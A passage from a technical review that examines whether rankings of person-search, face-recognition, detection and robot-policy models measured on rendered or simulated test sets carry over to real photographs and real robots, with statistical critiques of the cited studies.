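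Accuracy depends heavily on the test set. After training on CUHK03, TransMatcher, the strongest algorithm overall, scored 70.0% on Market-1501, 46.8% on MSMT17 and 41.4% on the rendered ClonedPerson set. Accuracy varies at least as much among real sets as between real and rendered ones. After training on MSMT17, TransMatcher scored 80.2% on Market-1501 and 22.8% on CUHK03. Because accuracy figures do not transfer even from one real set to another, there is no single real accuracy for rendered sets to match.

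Kang therefore concentrated on the order of the ten algorithms and measured rank agreement with Kendall's correlation. The correlation between ClonedPerson and a real set averaged 0.866, which means that about three of the 45 pairs of algorithms swapped places. As a baseline, Kang also measured the agreement between pairs of real sets, which averaged 0.870, or again about three swapped pairs. So moving from a real set to the rendered one changed the ranking about as much as moving to another real set did.

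Kang then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the nine correlations between real sets differ in distribution from the 12 between a real set and ClonedPerson. The test measures the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that lie below the same value. With groups this small, the difference must exceed 0.599 to be significant at the usual 5% level. It was 0.17 (p = 0.99), and Kang concluded that the distributions are identical.

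That conclusion is too strong because the test could miss a large difference. If seven of the 12 correlations with ClonedPerson had been lower than all nine correlations between real sets, the difference in shares could have been 7/12, or 0.583, and the test would not have detected it. The test also assumes that the 21 values are independent, and they are not. The 12 correlations with ClonedPerson rest on only five lists of ClonedPerson scores, one for each training collection, so one odd list affects two or three correlations.

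The averages are better evidence. If the values were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 0.035, so ClonedPerson's true agreement with real sets could be about 0.07 lower than the agreement between real sets. That is one or two more swapped pairs out of 45. The real uncertainty is larger because the values depend on each other.

Much of the agreement also comes from easy comparisons. Kang sorts the algorithms roughly into a top group of three, a middle group of three and a bottom group of four, so 33 of the 45 pairs compare algorithms from different groups. A test set that got those 33 right and ordered the algorithms within each group at random would reach a Kendall correlation of 0.73 on average. The result was almost exactly this when the algorithms trained on CUHK03. ClonedPerson and Market-1501 agreed on all 33 of those pairs but on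 only six of the 12 pairs within groups, while the two real sets, Market-1501 and MSMT17, differed on just one pair. ClonedPerson did better with other training collections. After training on RandPerson, a rendered collection, the algorithms ranked in the same order on all three test sets.

The best algorithm on ClonedPerson, a rendered test set, was usually also the best on real sets. TransMatcher came first on ClonedPerson with all five training collections and in 10 of 12 tests on real sets. It lost the other two to QAConv-GS by half a point or less. But its average lead over QAConv-GS was 7.4 points on ClonedPerson and only 1.6 points on the real sets. The rendered margin would mislead a buyer deciding whether TransMatcher was worth a higher price.

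### Models that learned from different images

Each of Kang's rankings compares ten algorithms trained on the same images. Developers often have to choose instead between a model trained on photographs and one trained on renders. Kang did not rank models across training collections, but they can be ranked that way from the published scores. These are the scores of one algorithm, MGN, after training on each of the five collections.

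| MGN trained on | Market-1501, real (%) | MSMT17, real (%) | CUHK03, real (%) | ClonedPerson, rendered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUHK03 (real) | 63.9 | 28.0 | – | 28.9 |
| Market-1501 (real) | – | 32.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| MSMT17 (real) | 73.8 | – | 21.8 | 39.2 |
| RandPerson (rendered) | 57.2 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 59.4 |
| UnrealPerson (rendered) | 68.1 | 27.2 | 12.9 | 53.4 |

MGN trained on RandPerson ranks first of the five on ClonedPerson and last on every real test set. MGN trained on CUHK03 scores 6.7 points higher than it on Market-1501 but 30.5 points lower on ClonedPerson.

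Seven of the ten algorithms score higher on Market-1501 when trained on CUHK03 than when trained on RandPerson, and nine of the ten do on MSMT17. But on ClonedPerson, all ten score higher when trained on RandPerson, by 24 to 33 points.

The gap equation explains why rankings matched much better among models trained on the same collection. A model that has learned from renders has probably adapted to their look, so it loses less when the test images are renders too. Models share most of this effect only if they trained on the same collection. With Market-1501 as the real test set, MGN trained on CUHK03 scores 35 points lower on ClonedPerson than on Market-1501, while MGN trained on RandPerson scores 2.2 points higher. These gaps differ by 37.2 points, far more than the 6.7-point margin between the two models on real images.

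A rendered test set can rank even two rendered training collections in the wrong order. All ten algorithms scored higher on the real test sets Market-1501 and MSMT17 when trained on UnrealPerson than when trained on RandPerson, but on the rendered ClonedPerson all ten scored higher when trained on RandPerson. Two of RandPerson's creators also made ClonedPerson, so the two collections may share details of character design or scene construction that UnrealPerson lacks, though this is a guess that Kang does not investigate. Still, a rendered test set can favour models trained on renders similar to its own.

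Kang noticed that training on renders raised scores on ClonedPerson, took this as confirmation that rendered training data works better, and suggested that research on the problem could use renders for both training and testing. Results on the real test sets support the claim about training data only for some algorithms. TransMatcher scored best on Market-1501 and MSMT17 after training on UnrealPerson, but MGN always scored best after training on photographs. Testing only on ClonedPerson would not have shown this difference between the algorithms.

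Gaidon and colleagues trained the trackers' car detector on either the five real videos or the five clones, then tested it on seven other real videos to measure how much worse it performed after training on renders.

| Training videos | DP-MCF on real video (%) | MDP on real video (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clones only | 64.3 | 63.7 |
| Real only | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Clones, then real | 76.7 | 78.7 |

Training on clones alone lowered DP-MCF's score by 7.6 points and MDP's by 14.4, and it changed which tracker was better. The clones were still useful as a first stage before training on real video. Cabon and colleagues repeated the comparison for DP-MCF. Their detector gave 83.9% after training on real videos, 60.6% after training on the old clones and 71.5% after training on the new ones, so the better graphics removed about half of the loss. But the same graphics had mixed results in testing, where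 they moved SfmLearner's error on scene 02 further from the real figure.

These results matter for comparisons of commercial vision-language models on renders, such as the one by Perrault and colleagues. Outsiders usually do not know how many rendered images each company trained on, or which renderer made them. If one company used many more than another, its model could lead on a rendered test without being better on photographs, and readers could not tell this from the rendered scores.

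### Twelve sets of artificial faces

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of artificial test sets in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, testing 24 models on seven real test sets and 12 synthetic ones. Image generators made the synthetic faces, in two cases with the help of 3D face models, so the results bear on rendering only indirectly. Still, the study shows more clearly than any other how much artificial test sets can differ from each other.

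A face-recognition model scores how similar two faces are and accepts them as the same person if the score exceeds a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the model accepts different people at the same rate as it rejects genuine matches. For six of the 12 synthetic sets, the table gives the average correlation with the seven real sets. The last column averages the rank correlation over the equal error rate and three stricter measures.

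| Synthetic test set | Pearson, equal error rate | Spearman, equal error rate | Spearman, four measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Vec2Face | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Digi2Real | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| CemiFace | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.31 | −0.38 | −0.52 |

Almost every rendered test set looks good when judged by Pearson's correlation. Error rates on SynMulti-PIE correlate at 0.85 with those on real faces, but its ranking of the models is unrelated to the real ranking. A few very weak models among the 24 could explain the difference.

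The two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, rank models about as well as real sets do. On the strictest measure, the share of genuine matches a model rejects when its threshold accepts no impostors, each real set's average rank correlation with the other real sets is between 0.58 and 0.78. MorphFace averages 0.79 with the real sets and Vec2Face 0.77. When the threshold accepts one impostor in 1,000, the real sets' averages rise to between 0.89 and 0.97. The paper gives MorphFace's average at this threshold as 0.88 in one table and 0.95 in another, so it is unclear whether MorphFace matches the real sets or falls slightly short.

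Absolute scores transfer from rendered to real sets only for the easier measures. Models' accuracy on MorphFace and on a real set differed by an average of 3 percentage points, but on the strictest measure the average difference was about 24 points. Borsukiewicz and colleagues recommend using the two best rendered sets to estimate real accuracy and equal error rate, but only to rank models on the stricter measures.

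A developer without real face images would struggle to identify those two sets among the 12. The sets that ranked the models least accurately, ControlFace10k and SynMulti-PIE, are the ones their makers designed for testing. In ControlFace10k, different people look too alike, so models confuse them. In SynMulti-PIE, the similarity scores of same-person and different-person pairs overlap by about the same amount for good and bad models. Borsukiewicz and colleagues infer that some of its pairs are too varied for any reasonable model to match, while others are too alike to be a challenge. The median of the 12 average rank correlations is 0.63.

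To measure realism, Borsukiewicz and colleagues computed the statistical distance between each synthetic set and the real ones, using the features that a face-recognition network extracts from the pictures. The sets furthest from real faces ranked models poorly, but among the closer sets, distance did not reliably predict ranking quality. CemiFace was closer to the real sets than MorphFace or Vec2Face, but its rank correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.87 for the other two. The researchers think variety matters more, and that a good set needs pictures of each person that differ a lot while different people remain distinguishable.

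Training data may also have distorted some of these rankings. Seven of the 24 models were trained only on synthetic faces, and some of those used faces from the same generators as the test sets, such as HyperFace and IDiff-Face. If Kang's results apply here, such a model could score too well on the test set that resembles its training images, and so rank too high on it.

### Test sets that differ in content

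When synthetic images also differ from the photographs in content, it is hard to tell what caused a change in scores or rankings. The two drone tests by Zhi and colleagues are an example. Their generated road-debris images preserved the ranking of four systems, but their generated traffic images moved the detector Faster R-CNN from first place to last.

The debris images were more closely tied to real images than the traffic images were. The researchers used an image generator to add debris to frames from drone footage of city roads, so the viewpoint and general scene were real. The photographs and the generated images also contained almost the same number of objects per image, about 5.5. A different generator made the traffic images, and Zhi and colleagues had no detailed record of how it worked.

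Even the debris set reproduced little beyond the systems' ranking. The systems scored lower on it and made different mistakes. Rex-Omni, the weakest, raised 1.9 false alarms per image on the photographs and 10.2 on the generated images, although it found about as much real debris on both. A tester with only the generated images would have concluded that false alarms make Rex-Omni nearly unusable, but on the photographs it raised only slightly more than the second-best system, Qwen3-VL, which raised 1.6 per image.

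Zhi and colleagues also drew 10,000 random samples of 76 images from the 200 generated ones, to match the number of photographs. Gemini came first in every sample, but the full order of the four systems matched their order on the photographs in only 71% of samples.

In the traffic test, only Faster R-CNN moved in the ranking between the photographs and the generated images, while the other three detectors kept their order relative to one another. All four had trained on images from VisDrone, the collection the photographs came from, so the photographs were familiar material, unlike the generated images. A different collection of real drone photographs might also have changed the order. Zhi and colleagues did not test this, so their result cannot show whether the ranking changed because the images were generated or because they were unfamiliar.

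The researchers compared the content of the generated images with real pictures of the same situations. Pedestrians appear in 81% of the real illegal-parking pictures and in none of the generated ones. The generated scenes also have few small objects. For each situation, the researchers set a size limit that a quarter of the objects in the real pictures fall below. In the generated pictures of illegal fishing, illegal parking and water rescue, about 1% of the objects or fewer fall below it. The researchers don't attribute the changed ranking to any of these differences, because the study was not designed to test that. Detectors often differ in how well they find small objects, so a tester would be wise to match object sizes before trusting a comparison.

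In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026), all seven vision-language models tested agreed with human descriptions more often on photographs of streets than on artificial street scenes. Twelve people from community organisations in Montreal described 50 images of each kind on 30 points, such as the lighting, the seating and the overall impression, and the models answered the same questions. The paper calls the artificial scenes renders, but an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, made them.

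The gap has the same sign for all seven models, which suggests that much of it is shared, but their ranking could still differ between the two sets. The scores also depend on the human descriptions. Each image had only one to three annotators, and Mushkani notes that artificial scenes can change the cues that both people and models rely on. If annotators agreed less about the artificial scenes, the models would score lower on them even if they recognized what was in both kinds of scene equally well.

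In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) asked models which objects appear in both of two pictures. Their main test is 45% photographs and 55% Unreal Engine renders, with three to seven objects in a scene. The best model tested, GPT-4o, got 35% of the examples completely right. A second test uses only renders, with eight to 16 objects in a scene, and the best score was about 1%. The drop cannot be attributed to rendering, because the scenes are also more crowded. A developer also could not use the second test to choose among these models, since all of them scored close to zero.

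## Do rankings of robot policies survive the move from simulator to robot?

Robotics researchers have compared simulated and real results many times, often with recent models. They usually test policies, which are programs that turn camera images, and often a written instruction, into robot movements. Real trials are slow and expensive, so developers would like to choose between policies in a simulator. In studies that publish full rankings, the best policy in simulation was usually also the best on the robot, but the order of the others often changed.

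Rankings of robot policies are only indirect evidence about rendered stress tests, because they can change between simulator and robot for reasons other than the images. Unlike a classifier, a policy acts on each image and so changes the next one, which lets small errors build up. The simulator must also imitate friction, contact and motor response, and errors in any of these can widen the gap between simulated and real scores.

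### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether the results of a 2019 navigation contest, run in the Habitat simulator, would hold on a real robot. Each model had to drive to a given point and stop within 20 cm of it. The researchers set up obstacles in a laboratory, scanned the room in 3D, loaded the scan into the simulator and ran nine models in both the real room and the simulated one.

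With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. It was 0.603 for a second score that also rewards short routes, and nine of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on the real robot. The main cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real one stopped. Models trained in the simulator had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. Like the person-search algorithms trained on renders, they scored too well in the artificial world because they had adapted to it, but in this case better graphics would not have helped.

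Kadian and colleagues then searched for simulator settings that raised the correlation. It reached 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the second score, and the number of swapped pairs fell to five. These figures are imprecise because they come from only nine models. The approximate 95% interval is 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844, and −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18. The tuned correlations are probably also too high, because the search favours settings that happen to suit these nine models.

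### Tuning to the robot's movements

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for robot arms that pick up and move objects. Their policies had trained on recordings of real robots, so the policies could not have learned to exploit the simulator's flaws.

They tuned their simulator to match the robot's movements. They replayed a real arm's recorded commands in the simulator and measured how far the simulated hand strayed from the real one in position and rotation. A random search then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to reduce the difference. This step doesn't use any policy's success rate, so it can't favour one policy by fitting its score.

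In about 1,500 trials with several open-source policies, Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. To make the simulated images look more like real ones, they placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and took the objects' textures from photographs. The visual gap between simulation and reality was therefore probably smaller than in a fully rendered test.

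### High and low agreement in 2026

Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, report some of the highest agreement so far. They tested policies in thousands of simulated rooms without extra training and compared the results with other researchers' published real-world scores. For picking up objects, the comparison covered 752 real tasks and gave a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The simulated rooms were not copies of the real ones, which supports Li and colleagues' view that a simulator need not reproduce a real scene exactly. For opening and closing things such as drawers, the correlations were also positive but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

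Kim and colleagues list four manipulation systems, but the Spearman correlation of 0.98 can't come from four untied scores, which can only give 1, 0.8 or less. The correlation must therefore include other policies or several results for the same policy.

*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real performance for four policies. The team tested each policy in familiar scenes, in new scenes, with new objects, and with new objects in new scenes, running 100 simulated trials and 20 real ones per configuration. They used a generative model to turn a panoramic photograph into a simulated room, so the result is less direct evidence about ordinary rendering.

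*A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker agreement between simulation and reality. For nine models from RoboDojo, a benchmark with simulated and real tasks, Spearman correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure of performance. On the six tasks common to both settings, every model made less progress overall in reality than in simulation.

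### Pooling over tasks

The correlations differ partly because a point sometimes stands for a policy and sometimes for a policy on a particular task or kind of scene. Pooling points of the second kind can hide a wrong ranking of the policies. The table gives invented success rates, in percent, for three policies on three tasks.

| Task | A, real | A, simulated | B, real | B, simulated | C, real | C, simulated |
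|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 80 | 90 |
| Open a drawer | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| Insert a plug | 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 30 |

Policy A is the best on every real task and the worst on every simulated one. Yet across all nine data points, the Pearson correlation is 0.95 and the Spearman correlation is 0.8. Both are high because plugs are much harder than blocks in both settings, and results differ far more between tasks than between policies. A developer who relied on the simulator would choose C, which is 10 points worse than A on every real task.

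Averaging each policy's scores over the tasks before computing the correlation shows that the simulator reverses the ranking. The averages are 60, 55 and 50 on the real robot and 50, 55 and 60 in simulation, so their correlation is −1. Computing a separate correlation for each task would also give −1.

*WorldComposer* reports a correlation of 0.91, pooled over four policies and four kinds of scene. Policies usually do better in familiar scenes than in new ones, so part of the correlation probably comes from differences in scene difficulty. Lu and colleagues write that the policies' ranking also stayed the same, which matters more to a developer choosing a policy. A pooled correlation is still useful for learning which situations are hard.

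### Close scores and few successes

Liu and colleagues used one point per model, which is the right choice for testing a ranking, but most of their models had nearly equal scores. The table shows success rates for the nine models. The counts, calculated from the published percentages, add up to the reported total of 1,470 real attempts.

| Model | Real successes | Real attempts | Real success (%) | Simulated success (%) |
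|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 29 | 170 | 17.1 | 8.7 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 8 | 170 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6 | 170 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 4 | 170 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| X-VLA | 4 | 170 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| π0 | 3 | 170 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| StarVLA-α | 3 | 170 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 1 | 160 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0 | 120 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

π0.5 is clearly the best model on the real robots and also has the highest simulated score of the nine. The order of the others rests on a handful of successes. InternVLA-A1 ranks second in reality and StarVLA-α shares sixth place, but they succeeded only eight and three times. If two equally good models had 11 successes between them, a split at least that uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. Repeating the real trials could therefore change much of the order without any simulator being involved.

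The reported correlations of 0.18 to 0.58 also depend on how performance is measured. Recalculating from the published tables gives 0.58 for success rate and 0.18 for the furthest progress a model makes in a typical attempt. Without π0.5, these fall to 0.40 and −0.17. The Pearson correlation for success rate is 0.71 with all nine models, so some of the difference from the other studies' 0.91 and 0.96 comes from the choice of statistic.

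The two leaderboards also cover different tasks. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, of which Liu and colleagues matched only six. The difference in tasks may explain why π0.5 succeeds about twice as often on the real tasks as on the simulated ones, even though it made less progress in reality on the matched tasks.

Another model estimates the progress scores from videos, which adds a source of error. In a separate test, it correctly classified whether a robot was getting closer to its goal or further away 84% of the time, but it detected only half of the cases in which the robot was getting further away. If it makes different mistakes on simulated and real video, the ranking of the policies could change even when the robots behave identically.

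### Tasks that need precise contact

Some tasks are easier to simulate than others. Liu and colleagues found that models filling a pen holder made more progress on average in reality than in simulation. Most models made much less progress in reality when hanging mugs, inserting tubes or sorting objects, while some had smaller losses when stacking bowls and sweeping blocks. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the need for precise alignment and to complex contact, which simulators reproduce less well.

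In the full simulated benchmark, by contrast, models did best on the category RoboDojo calls precision tasks. The categories don't match the six shared tasks exactly, but a developer who saw only the simulated results could easily mistake precise work for a strength of these models.

The picking task in *MolmoSpaces* is easier to pass. A policy succeeds if it lifts the object by at least 1 cm, so an imperfect grip is often enough. This may partly explain why the ranking carried over so well. Even there, the margin between two policies depended on the wording of the instruction. π0.5 beat the older π0 by 14% with some wordings, but Kim and colleagues found that the two came within 1% of each other with phrases common in the policies' training data.

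Classifiers don't handle objects, so poorly simulated contact cannot change their ranking. Low agreement between simulator and robot rankings on mugs and tubes is therefore weak evidence against rendered image tests. Wording could still matter for vision-language models, because they also respond to written questions.

### Five policies in three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* shows the visual part of the problem more clearly. The researchers ran five policies on nine table-top tasks with a real robot arm, and rebuilt the tasks in three simulators: VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM (SIMPLER lacked two of them). They introduced four kinds of change separately, and the table gives the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings for each.

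| Simulator | Blur, contrast or lighting | Layout of objects | Wording of instruction | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

No simulator is best in every column, and one that ranks policies well in one kind of test can fail in another. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in exactly the right order when the researchers reworded instructions, but in an order unrelated to the right one when they changed the look of the scene.

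A high correlation over five policies can also easily arise by chance, since a random ordering would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The evidence is somewhat clearer on whether simulators identify the best policy. In both REALM and VLA-Arena, the policy that did best in simulation also did best on the real robot for three of the four kinds of change. In SIMPLER, this held for two of three.

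The researchers suspected that differences between the real and simulated objects might explain some of the disagreement. To check, they replaced a banana in REALM with five other foods, including corn and a hot dog, and gave the policies a little training on each. The success rates changed but the order of the policies did not. They concluded that the quality of the simulator matters more than an exact match of objects. The test supports this only in part. It shows that the order is stable inside REALM, but the order could still be wrong if an error affects all the foods equally.

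### Training the policies in the simulator first

*A Practical Recipe* mainly recommends adapting policies to the simulator before testing them. The researchers recorded a few demonstrations of each task in REALM and briefly trained all five policies on them. The average Spearman correlation with the real ranking rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and the average MMRV, which weights ranking mistakes by the gap in the policies' real performance, fell from 0.030 to 0.015.

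The gap equation suggests why this could work. Policies differ in how well their earlier training prepared them for a particular simulator's look and behaviour, and these differences are part of the model-specific gap. Giving every policy a little extra training may even them out. This training was not meant to raise scores, and some policies did worse on a block-stacking task afterwards.

Training on five demonstrations per task improved several measures, and training on ten gave the best overall agreement with reality. With 20, the ranking remained reasonable, but the pattern of which changes hurt each policy matched reality less well than before any training. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks, which made them less sensitive to changes such as a new instruction.

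The size of the improvement is uncertain. Each policy had only about 45 real attempts for each kind of change, so if policies succeed about half the time, the difference between two of them is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. REALM's MMRV values before the extra training imply that no pair it ranked wrongly was more than 12 points apart in reality. The training therefore mostly changed the order of policies that the real trials could not reliably tell apart. SIMPLER made more serious mistakes. With reworded instructions, it reversed at least one pair that was 23 points or more apart on the real robot.

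If a developer trains a policy on simulated demonstrations before testing it, the score also applies to the adapted policy, but the developer will probably deploy the original. A tester could likewise train classifiers on a few renders first, but this might change the weaknesses that the stress test is meant to find.

### When the next policies arrive

Simulators are most useful for judging policies that nobody has yet tried on a robot. High agreement between simulator and robot results on older policies is evidence that the simulator will rank new ones correctly, but only if its flaws affect the old and new policies in a similar way.

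The rankings may change. Kim and colleagues found that π0.5 depends heavily on the robot's wrist camera. In simulation, covering that camera cut the policy's success rate to 2%, while covering the outside camera cut it only to 20%. If a team tunes a simulator using policies that rely mainly on the outside camera, the tuning could make simulated scores match real ones without correcting flaws in the simulated wrist view. The simulator would then rank a policy like π0.5 too low.

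Close agreement between SIMPLER and real robots for one set of policies does not guarantee close agreement for another. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance for the policies they tested, but *A Practical Recipe* reports an average Spearman correlation of only 0.40 for five other policies. The second study also used a different real robot setup and different tasks, so the change in policies may not be the reason for the drop.

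The risk is greater when a team chooses settings by how well they reproduce a known ranking. Kadian and colleagues did this with the simulator's settings, and *A Practical Recipe* does something similar when it identifies ten demonstrations as the best amount of training. With enough settings to choose from, some will match the known ranking by chance. A team can check for this by tuning on some policies and measuring agreement on others, preferably ones with different training data and a different design. The held-out policies also need real trials, so the check uses some of the robot time the simulator was supposed to save.

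## Does a factor that hurts a model in simulation hurt it in reality too?

Testers look for conditions that make a model fail by changing one factor at a time in a renderer or simulator. In the studies that changed the same factors in reality, the factors that did the most harm in simulation usually did a lot of harm in reality too. The milder factors often ranked in a different order, and few studies have tested whether a factor does as much harm in reality as in simulation.

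Suppose dim light lowers a model's accuracy on renders by 12 points and a cluttered background lowers it by 5. A tester might conclude that dim light also lowers accuracy on photographs, which is a claim about the sign of the effect. Claiming that dim light does more harm than clutter (the order) takes more evidence, and claiming that dim light lowers accuracy on photographs by about 12 points (the size) takes still more. By the gap equation, the sign carries over unless the rendering gap changes between bright and dim scenes by enough to outweigh the real effect. The order carries over if the errors that such changes add to the two effects differ by less than the real effects do. The size carries over only if the gap hardly changes.

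### Five factors on a real robot

Xie, Lee and colleagues (*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, 2023) tested directly how the factors rank. Their robot had to pick up a named object, such as a drink can, from a counter. They changed the lighting with coloured LED lamps, covered the counter or the wall behind it with patterned paper, added unfamiliar objects, and moved the camera by turning the robot's head. The table gives the success rates, with counts calculated from the percentages and the number of trials.

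| Change | Successes | Attempts | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | 32 | 36 | 88.9 |
| New lighting | 20 | 24 | 83.3 |
| New surrounding objects | 29 | 36 | 80.6 |
| New table texture | 19 | 36 | 52.8 |
| New camera position | 11 | 24 | 45.8 |

The robot succeeded 91.7% of the time when no factor was changed. Xie and colleagues also changed the same factors in a physics simulator, using smaller policies that moved a block, emptied a bin or opened a door. Table texture and camera position again hurt performance more than the other three factors.

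The split between milder and harsher factors was the same in simulation and on the real robot, but the order within the milder group was not. Xie and colleagues nevertheless describe the order as consistent. New backgrounds did the least harm on the real robot, but in simulation they did more harm than new lighting or new surrounding objects. The researchers suggest that the real policy had already seen many backgrounds in training. The difference could also be due to chance, because 32 successes out of 36 and 29 out of 36 are too close to show which factor is milder. The 28-point difference between surrounding objects and table texture is much harder to explain by chance.

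The simulated and real policies differed in design, training data and tasks, so the agreement shows that some factors tend to be hard for robots of this kind. It is weaker evidence that a simulator can find the weaknesses of one policy. Training also changes how much a factor hurts. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of simulated training environments from 5 to 100, the largest loss fell from 40 percentage points to less than 10.

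### What R² leaves out

Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, varied 14 factors in simulation across 20 tasks. They rebuilt four of the tasks (sliding a block, fitting a peg, scooping up a cube and placing a chess piece) with 3D-printed objects, and describe real versions of all the factors except friction and mass. The simulated and real success rates had a mean R² of 0.614. R², here the square of Pearson's correlation, is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit to the other set accounts for.

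| R² | Factors |
|---|---|
| 0.74 to 0.94 | Table colour (the highest), light colour, background texture, extra objects; colour, texture and size of the receiving object |
| 0.46 to 0.52 | Colour of the handled object, table texture, camera position |

The receiving object is the one the robot acts on indirectly, such as the rack for a wine bottle. If 0.614 is the plain average over the 12 factors, the remaining two factors, the handled object's texture and size, average at most about 0.3.

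These figures don't directly test the sign, order or size of any factor's effect. Each data point is one run of one task, so a high R² mostly means that tasks that were hard for the robot with, say, a red tablecloth were also hard in simulation with one. Suppose four tasks have success rates of 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% with an ordinary table, both in simulation and on the robot. A red tablecloth raises every rate by 10 points in simulation and lowers every rate by 10 points on the robot. R² is then 1, although the simulated effect has the wrong sign.

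Squaring a correlation also removes its sign, which affected one published result. In another experiment, Pumacay and colleagues combined several factors in the laboratory, then built realistic scenes with the same changes, such as a cluttered workbench. Both versions used the real robot, with five trials of ten attempts each. The averages and correlations below are calculated from the published trial results.

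| Combined changes | Laboratory success (%) | Realistic scene success (%) | Published R² | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects, object size | 24 | 12 | 0.75 | −0.87 |
| Extra objects, light colour | 64 | 46 | 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Extra objects, object size, light colour, table texture | 36 | 20 | 0.83 | −0.91 |

Average success is better evidence of agreement between the two settings than the 0.75 and 0.83 that Pumacay and colleagues cite as strong agreement. For both figures, the laboratory trials with more successes were paired with realistic trials that had fewer. The pairing means little anyway, because the five trials in each setting were repeats under the same conditions. The three combinations ranked in the same order by average success in both settings, though success was 12 to 18 points lower in the realistic scenes.

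Average success rates are also more informative than R² for the 12 single factors. For five of them, including table texture and extra objects, the simulated and real rates differed by less than 5%. Table texture has one of the lower R² values, so a simulator can match the average under a factor well while matching individual tasks poorly. Changing the colour of the handled object cut real success by 82.6% and was also among the most harmful factors in simulation, so the harm clearly carried over. Changing the object's size raised real success by 4.34%, which is at most five extra successes in 120 attempts, too few to show whether the change helps or hurts.

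The simulated and real results also come from separately trained copies of the model. Pumacay and colleagues trained one copy of PerAct, a policy that works from a 3D reconstruction of the scene, on simulated demonstrations and another on 20 real demonstrations, five for each task. The experiment therefore tests whether one design and training method produces the same weaknesses in simulation and in reality. A rendered stress test instead gives unfamiliar renders to a single model, usually one trained on photographs. The experiment avoided much of that difficulty, so its simulated and real results may agree more closely than a tester's would.

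### The same policies in both worlds

Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, ran the same three trained policies in simulation and on a real robot. They tested the policies on seven tasks under five changes to the look or physical set-up of the scene, using nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by how many stages the robot completed, such as reaching, grasping and lifting.

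Real and simulated scores correlated strongly, both overall and under each change separately (p < 0.001 in every case). If each point stands for one policy on one task, there are 21 points per change, and p < 0.001 implies a correlation of at least 0.67. As in Colosseum, the correlation is partly due to some tasks being hard everywhere. But the real and simulated scores were also close to equal, which is better evidence about the size of effects, because if the scores match both with and without a change, the loss from the change must match too.

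The evidence for any one task is still coarse, since 800 pairs spread over 105 combinations leave fewer than eight attempts each. Sedlacek and colleagues also checked only five of REALM's 15 kinds of change, all visual or physical. They did not compare REALM's results for reworded instructions with real trials, and *A Practical Recipe* later found that REALM ranked policies less accurately under reworded instructions than under changed layouts.

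Sedlacek and colleagues replayed one robot movement in simulation and in reality to examine the visual gap between them alone. The attention maps of the policy π0, which record how heavily it weights each part of an image, had a similarity of 0.85 out of 1 over about 280 frames. It is hard to tell whether 0.85 is high without a similarity score for two real videos of the same movement.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

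In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared the predicted order and size of factors' effects with real results, using edited photographs instead of a simulator. The study therefore bears on rendering only indirectly, but its comparison with reality is unusually thorough. They ran two robot-arm policies under 12 changed conditions, with at least 20 real attempts per policy and condition, or more than 500 in all. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby, and a different table height.

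The researchers predicted the policy's success rate under each condition in two steps. First, an image generator edited photographs from the start of ordinary attempts to show the change, and a vision-language model picked the best of four versions. Second, the researchers calculated an anomaly score for each of 100 edited pictures, which measures how far the picture is from the training pictures in the policy's internal representation. They set a threshold so that the share of ordinary pictures above it matched the policy's ordinary failure rate, about 35%. The predicted success rate was the share of edited pictures below the threshold.

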